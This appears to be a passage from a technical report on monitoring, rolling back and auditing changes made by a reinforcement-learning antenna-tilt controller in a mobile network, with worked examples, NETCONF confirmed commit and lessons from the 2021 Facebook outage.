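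The score typically reaches the rollback threshold in half an hour for a cell that drops 40 calls an hour, and in a little over two hours for one that drops 20. Below about 14 calls an hour, or 0.72%, the score falls on average, so the test will probably miss a breach that small. A second score designed for a 20% rise would need about two days to reach the same threshold in a cell that drops 12 calls an hour, but the 24-hour expiry would end an unconfirmed change before then.

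Smith and Pai want software to roll back at the warning level, because waiting for a critical alarm lets avoidable damage build up. Their draft also requires a rollback if a change brings no improvement. That makes sense for an agent that repairs faults, since a repair without effect has failed. But a tilt controller that explores will take many harmless steps that change little, and reversing them all would undo most of its work. For noisy counts, it is better to stop further changes at the warning level and roll back at a higher one.

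The operator can also monitor the controller's reward. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides a sequential test that detects drops in reward and controls false alarms even when successive rewards depend on each other. The test can't detect harm that the reward doesn't measure, so it can't replace separate limits on KPIs.

### Comparison with untouched cells

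The score is reliable only if m is correct. A storm that doubles dropped calls everywhere will raise the score in every cell, including those the controller has not changed. Comparing the changed cell with unchanged cells can correct for this.

Suppose nine untouched cells drop 20 calls each during a storm, and the changed cell drops 22. If the change had no effect, we would expect the changed cell to drop a tenth of the 202 calls, or about 20, with chance typically moving that number by four. The comparison therefore gives no reason for a rollback, even though the changed cell's count is more than double that of a normal hour. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential form of this comparison for event rates that vary over time, as the rate of dropped calls does.

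Good comparison cells are hard to find because a tilt change also affects neighboring cells, and distant cells may have different weather and traffic. In *RANalyzer*, Shirkhani, Prasad and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons assume identical conditions, which radio networks don't provide. They ran more than 8,600 tests of 69 software releases on an experimental 5G network and found groups of tests with poor throughput despite a strong signal. Their system predicts performance from the signal and the load, and treats any difference between predicted and measured performance as a possible effect of the software.

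*Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions* (Roy, Applegate and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar idea to automatic changes on a live network, including antenna tilt. It shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. For example, five phones near a cell might each receive 10 megabits per second while five others have no signal. If the antenna tilts up and the near phones then receive 8 and the far ones 4, the average among connected phones falls from 10 to 6, although five more phones have service.

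The Veracity system learns how service quality normally depends on traffic, handovers and radio conditions. After a change to a cell, it compares the measured quality in that cell and its neighbours with the quality it predicts for the new conditions. In data from 643 cell towers, 114 of 119 significant falls in download speed coincided with unusual values of at least one of these factors. Engineers traced the other five to configuration changes and upgrades.

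For antenna tilt, this method can also hide real harm. If a steeper tilt weakens coverage, the radio measurements get worse and the model predicts more dropped calls, so the actual increase looks normal. The operator should therefore correct only for conditions the change can't affect, such as the weather, or use the comparison cells to estimate what the radio conditions would have been without the change.

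### Choosing a response

A warning should freeze changes in the cell and its neighbours while more data arrive. This keeps the controller from making the harm worse and makes its cause easier to identify. If the score then reaches the rollback threshold, the operator has several possible responses, some of which match the mobile standard's examples of fallback:

| Response | When it is suitable | What it does not fix |
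|---|---|---|
| Undo the last change | Harm appears soon after one change | Harm from earlier changes |
| Restore approved settings in the cell and its neighbours | Several changes may have combined, or undoing the last one did not help | A mismatch with conditions that have changed since approval |
| Hand over to the rule-based program | The controller keeps causing harm | Harmful settings that the rules leave in place |
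| Keep all settings frozen | The cause is unclear or the measurements may be faulty | Harm that is already happening |
| Stop learning | Recent training has made the policy worse, but the cells are within their limits | Bad choices by the existing policy |

For the 36 cells, the software can start by undoing the last change, because this is quick and disturbs the neighbours least. But if several controllers share the network, the last change may not have caused the breach. If the cell has not recovered within half an hour, the software can restore the approved tilts in the cell and its six neighbours. After a second rollback in the same cell within a week, the rule-based program can take over that cell.

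The software can restore a setting only if it has recorded the previous value. Smith and Pai require an agent to save the current state before each action and to cancel the action if it can't. After the action, the agent has to collect new measurements, because stored ones may predate the change. It also has to bypass any filter that suppresses repeated alarms, since the filter could hide that the problem has returned.

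### Linking properties to actions in an operating system

The operator should choose these responses in advance. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for specifying them, called Guardrails for the OS. It is designed for operating systems, which can also use learned programs to manage memory, storage and processors. Each guardrail has a property that should hold, an action to take when it doesn't, and a trigger that makes the software check the property at fixed intervals or whenever a particular function runs.

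The framework has four actions. REPORT logs the violation, REPLACE switches to a known safe program, RETRAIN starts training on newer data, and DEPRIORITIZE frees resources by slowing or stopping less important tasks. The properties can cover the learned program's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system. Saxena and colleagues argue that these checks are still needed with methods such as shielding, because those methods often rely on an approximate model of the real system.

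One published example of a guardrail monitors LinnOS, a learned program that predicts whether a storage device will respond slowly, so that the system can send the request to another copy of the data. The guardrail checks once a second whether more than 5% of requests were wrongly sent to slow devices. If so, it turns LinnOS off. In the published test, the average delay fell after this happened. The example has no rule for turning LinnOS on again.

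The tilt controller could use guardrails in the same form:

| Trigger | Property | Action if it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes | Every score is below 4.9 | Freeze the cell and its neighbours; alert an engineer |
| Every 15 minutes | Every score is below 8.9 | Undo the last change |
| 30 minutes after a rollback | The cell is recovering | Restore the approved tilts in the cell and its neighbours |
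| Every rollback | The cell had no other rollback in the past week | Hand the cell to the rule-based program |
| Every 15 minutes | Measurements are recent, and the software can write to the log | Freeze all 36 cells |

Saxena and colleagues warn that guardrails can trigger each other. Suppose one guardrail tilts an antenna up because too many calls drop at the edge of its cell, and another tilts it down because the signal then interferes with a neighbouring cell. The antenna could move back and forth indefinitely. The operator can give one guardrail priority and require an engineer's decision after, for example, two opposite corrections in a day.

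### Confirmed commit

The configuration protocol NETCONF can make a rollback part of the change itself. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, published as RFC 6241, defines an optional feature called confirmed commit. It works on devices that keep a candidate configuration, a draft that takes effect only when a client commits it:

1. The client edits the draft and sends a confirmed commit. The device applies the change and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds by default.
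2. If the client sends a second, confirming commit before the time runs out, the device keeps the change.
3. Otherwise, the device restores the earlier configuration without further instructions.

The device also restores the earlier configuration if it reboots before confirmation or, by default, if its connection to the client ends. The client can cancel the change early. According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, the rollback restores access if the change cut it off.

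If the tilt controller confirmed each change automatically, the rollback would protect against lost connections but not against harmful tilts. Having separate monitoring software confirm the changes would be safer. RFC 6241 supports this by letting the controller attach a token to the original commit, so that any permitted client with the token can confirm it. With a token, though, the device waits for the timer to expire before rolling back, even if the connection ends sooner.

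Ten minutes is long enough to check that the device still responds, but not to measure dropped calls, because a normal cell drops fewer than two in that time. The operator can set a longer timeout, but a rollback may then remove changes others have made to the same device. Enns strongly suggests locking the configuration to prevent this, but a 24-hour lock would keep engineers from doing other work. The 36-cell operator should use confirmed commit for the first few minutes and a separate 24-hour timer that restores only the tilt.

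The specification is also unclear about which value a device restores if a client makes two confirmed commits in a row and confirms neither. *Confirmed commit* (2013), a message to the IETF's NETCONF mailing list, raises this question. If an antenna moves from 4 degrees to 5 and then to 6, the device could restore 4 or 5. A proposed correction, quoted in Hedeland's message on RFC 6241 erratum 3821, would restore the state from before the whole sequence when the connection ends early. The IETF has held the correction for a future update, so the operator should test what its own equipment does.

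### The Facebook outage and independent recovery

A rollback fails if the original fault also disables the software or connections needed to carry it out. This happened at Facebook on 4 October 2021, in an outage that did not involve RL. According to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), a command meant to assess the capacity of the company's backbone network during routine maintenance took down all of the network's connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

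An automatic safety response then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, were designed to withdraw their routes from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a fault, but the whole backbone was down, so every location withdrew its routes and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers.

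Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres in the usual way, and the separate emergency network was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would normally use to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. Once the backbone was working again, engineers increased the load gradually to avoid overloading electrical systems and servers. They had practised this in drills, although none had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

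The audit tool had the same role as a shield, so its failure shows why recovery must not depend on the shield working. For the 36 cells, the timer that restores the approved tilts should run at each site, with those tilts stored there too, so that it works even if the operator's central servers or the links to them fail. The operator can test the timer by disconnecting the central servers in a drill and checking that the antennas return to their approved tilts. Engineers also need a way to reach the sites that doesn't use the network they are repairing.

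The DNS servers' response also shows that an action that is safe at one site can be dangerous when all sites take it at once. If software switches off any cell whose measurements look wrong, a fault in the measurement system could switch off all 36. The operator should limit how many cells an automatic response can take out of service at the same time.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an antenna's tilt does not recover calls that have already dropped. The total harm depends on how quickly the operator detects a breach and how much damage each permitted change can do, so a good rollback procedure does not justify looser limits.

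The old setting may also no longer suit the network. Suppose an antenna's approved tilt was 4 degrees, but a neighbouring site has since failed and 3 degrees would now be better. Returning to 4 would make coverage worse. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) describes Polyphony, a system that allows for such changes. It compares current performance with the best result in a recent period. If performance suddenly becomes much worse, Polyphony treats this as a sign that the network has changed, discards the old comparison and searches from the current settings instead of staying close to the previous best ones.

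Polyphony and a rollback rule therefore respond in opposite ways when performance suddenly gets worse. Returning to the old settings is right if the controller caused the problem, but may be wrong if the network changed. For the tilt controller, comparing against untouched cells can help distinguish these causes. If only the changed cell and its neighbours get worse, the software should roll back the change. If the whole area gets worse, it should freeze the settings and call an engineer.

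A rollback also does not reverse what other systems did in response. After one antenna tilts down, the controller may tilt a neighbouring antenna up to cover the gap, and a separate program may raise the neighbour's power. If the software restores only the first antenna, the two cells may overlap and interfere. The log should therefore link each change to later changes in nearby cells, so engineers can decide which to reverse together.

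### Repeated rollbacks

If the controller learns nothing from a rollback, it may make the same change again as soon as it can. Suppose each attempt causes 20 extra dropped calls and the software blocks the change for only a day afterwards. The controller could then cause 140 extra dropped calls in a week, even if every rollback works as intended.

Smith and Pai do not allow an agent to repeat a failed action until a person permits it or the original problem has cleared and returned. The second condition is too weak for antenna tilt. Heavy traffic that prompts a tilt change may disappear every night and return every morning, so the controller could repeat the failed change every day.

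A system can also make the conditions for an action stricter each time that action fails. *Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when putting lightly loaded cells to sleep. If cells often wake soon after going to sleep, the software lowers the load at which a cell counts as idle or observes it for longer before deciding. It also enforces minimum times between actions and can make a new setting expire automatically. The researchers tested the whole system in a simulation with nine cells and 20 phones, so they did not show how well this feature works on a live network.

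In each of the 36 cells, the operator could block a step for a day after its first rollback there and for a week after its second. After the third, only an engineer could allow it. The block should cover similar conditions in that cell but not extend to other cells, because a step that fails beside a new building may work well elsewhere.

### Rollbacks in the training data

The operator should keep the record of the harmful change, because the controller needs it to learn not to repeat the change. But a rollback can distort that record. If a cell drops 20 of 1,000 calls in the half hour after a change and 5 of 1,000 in the half hour after the rollback, its drop rate for the hour is 1.25%. The controller would learn from that figure, although the change caused a rate of 2%. The software should end the record when the rollback starts and calculate the reward from the first half hour alone.

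The log should also mark the rollback as an action by the guardrail. Otherwise, a supplier that later trains on the records may conclude that the policy chose to reverse the step. A controller that plans ahead should not count the guardrail's action as a successful next move by the policy, or it could learn that harmful steps carry little penalty because the guardrail always corrects them quickly.

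Even with correct labels, rollbacks tend to look more effective than they are. Software rolls changes back after unusually bad periods, some of which are due to chance. If a healthy cell that normally drops about ten calls an hour happens to drop 25, it will drop about ten in the next hour whether or not the software moves its antenna back. A program that trains on such records may attribute the 15 fewer dropped calls to the rollback. The operator can reduce this error by using planned trials, rather than emergency rollbacks, to estimate the effect of reversing a step.

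### Deciding whether to resume

Before the controller resumes, the operator should have evidence that the cell has recovered and a reason to expect that the same harm will not recur. In the 36-cell example, 120 or fewer dropped calls in ten hours is reasonable evidence that serious harm has ended. A cell still dropping 16 calls an hour would pass this test only about once in 1,000 times, although a cell dropping 12 an hour would pass about half the time.

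Engineers should also find the cause or block the harmful action, and check that every guardrail worked. If the cell's forecast was badly wrong, they should correct the shield's prediction model before the shield approves more changes there. Correcting it may take time. *RANPilot* (2026) found that several learned functions in radio networks performed worse after routine reconfigurations because the data had changed sharply, and that collecting enough new data to retrain them generally took a long time. Restoring many settings at once is also a reconfiguration, so models that worked before it may be less accurate afterwards.

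Software can let the controller resume after a false alarm, once the checks pass. After a serious breach, a person should decide whether it resumes, and the controller should return to an earlier stage of the deployment plan.

### A breach from start to recovery

Suppose all 36 cells have reached the stage where the controller may move antennas up to 2 degrees from their approved tilts. Cell 17 has an approved tilt of 4 degrees and is currently at 5. The monitoring software receives each 15-minute count five minutes after the period ends.

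| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The controller tilts the antenna to 6 degrees. The software has saved the previous tilt. |
| 09:20 | The first count arrives. The cell dropped 11 calls instead of the usual 2.5, and the score is 5.1. The software freezes the cell and its neighbours and alerts an engineer. |
| 09:35 | The second count is 10, and the score reaches 9.6. Untouched cells look normal, so the software orders a return to 5 degrees. |
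| 09:37 | A separate sensor confirms that the antenna has moved. |
| 09:50 | The third count is 6, mostly from before the rollback. |
| 10:05 | The fourth count is 3, which is close to normal. |
| 20:05 | The cell has dropped 102 calls in the ten hours since 10:00 and passes the recovery test. |
| 14:00 the next day | Engineers find that a new building blocks the steeper beam. They add it to the digital twin and forbid 6 degrees in this cell. |
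| 16:00 the next day | The guardrails pass their checks, and an engineer lets the controller resume in all 36 cells with a limit of 1 degree from the approved tilts. |

The cell dropped 30 calls between 09:00 and 10:00, compared with 10 in a normal hour, so the breach caused about 20 extra dropped calls. If the software had waited for a full hourly count, it would have rolled back half an hour later, after about 34 extra dropped calls. If it had relied only on the 24-hour expiry, there would have been about 720.

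The hour also counts as a serious breach, which the operator defines as 25 or more dropped calls. The controller therefore goes back one stage, and its four-week count restarts. Before the controller resumes, the software moves any antenna that is 2 degrees from its approved tilt back to within 1 degree of it.

To judge the decisions afterwards, an engineer needs more than a list of tilt changes. Li and colleagues log each change's old and new values, source, reason and time. Smith and Pai add the measurements that prompted the action, the state before and after it, the outcome, and whether a person approved it. They also log decisions not to raise an alarm, and recommend keeping records for at least 365 days. For an RL controller, the log also needs the policy's version, its inputs and its estimates for each possible action. The entries for cell 17 might include:

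| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Controller, policy version 12 | Proposed +1 degree; the log stores its inputs and the estimated values of −1, 0 and +1 |
| 09:00 | Shield | Predicted 0.53% dropped calls, with an upper bound of 0.58%; approved the change from 5 to 6 degrees |
| 09:20 | Monitor | 11 dropped calls, 2.5 expected; score 5.1; warning and freeze |
| 09:35 | Monitor | 10 dropped calls; score 9.6; untouched cells normal; rollback from 6 to 5 degrees without human approval |
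| 09:37 | Position sensor | Antenna at 5 degrees |
| 16:00 the next day | Engineer, by name | Cause, new restriction and permission to resume |

An engineer can see from these entries that the shield applied its limit correctly but used a bad forecast, since the actual rate was about 2%. The engineer can then use the stored inputs to rerun the forecast with the new building on the map. The monitoring software should keep the log on a separate server so a fault in the controller cannot erase or alter the entries.
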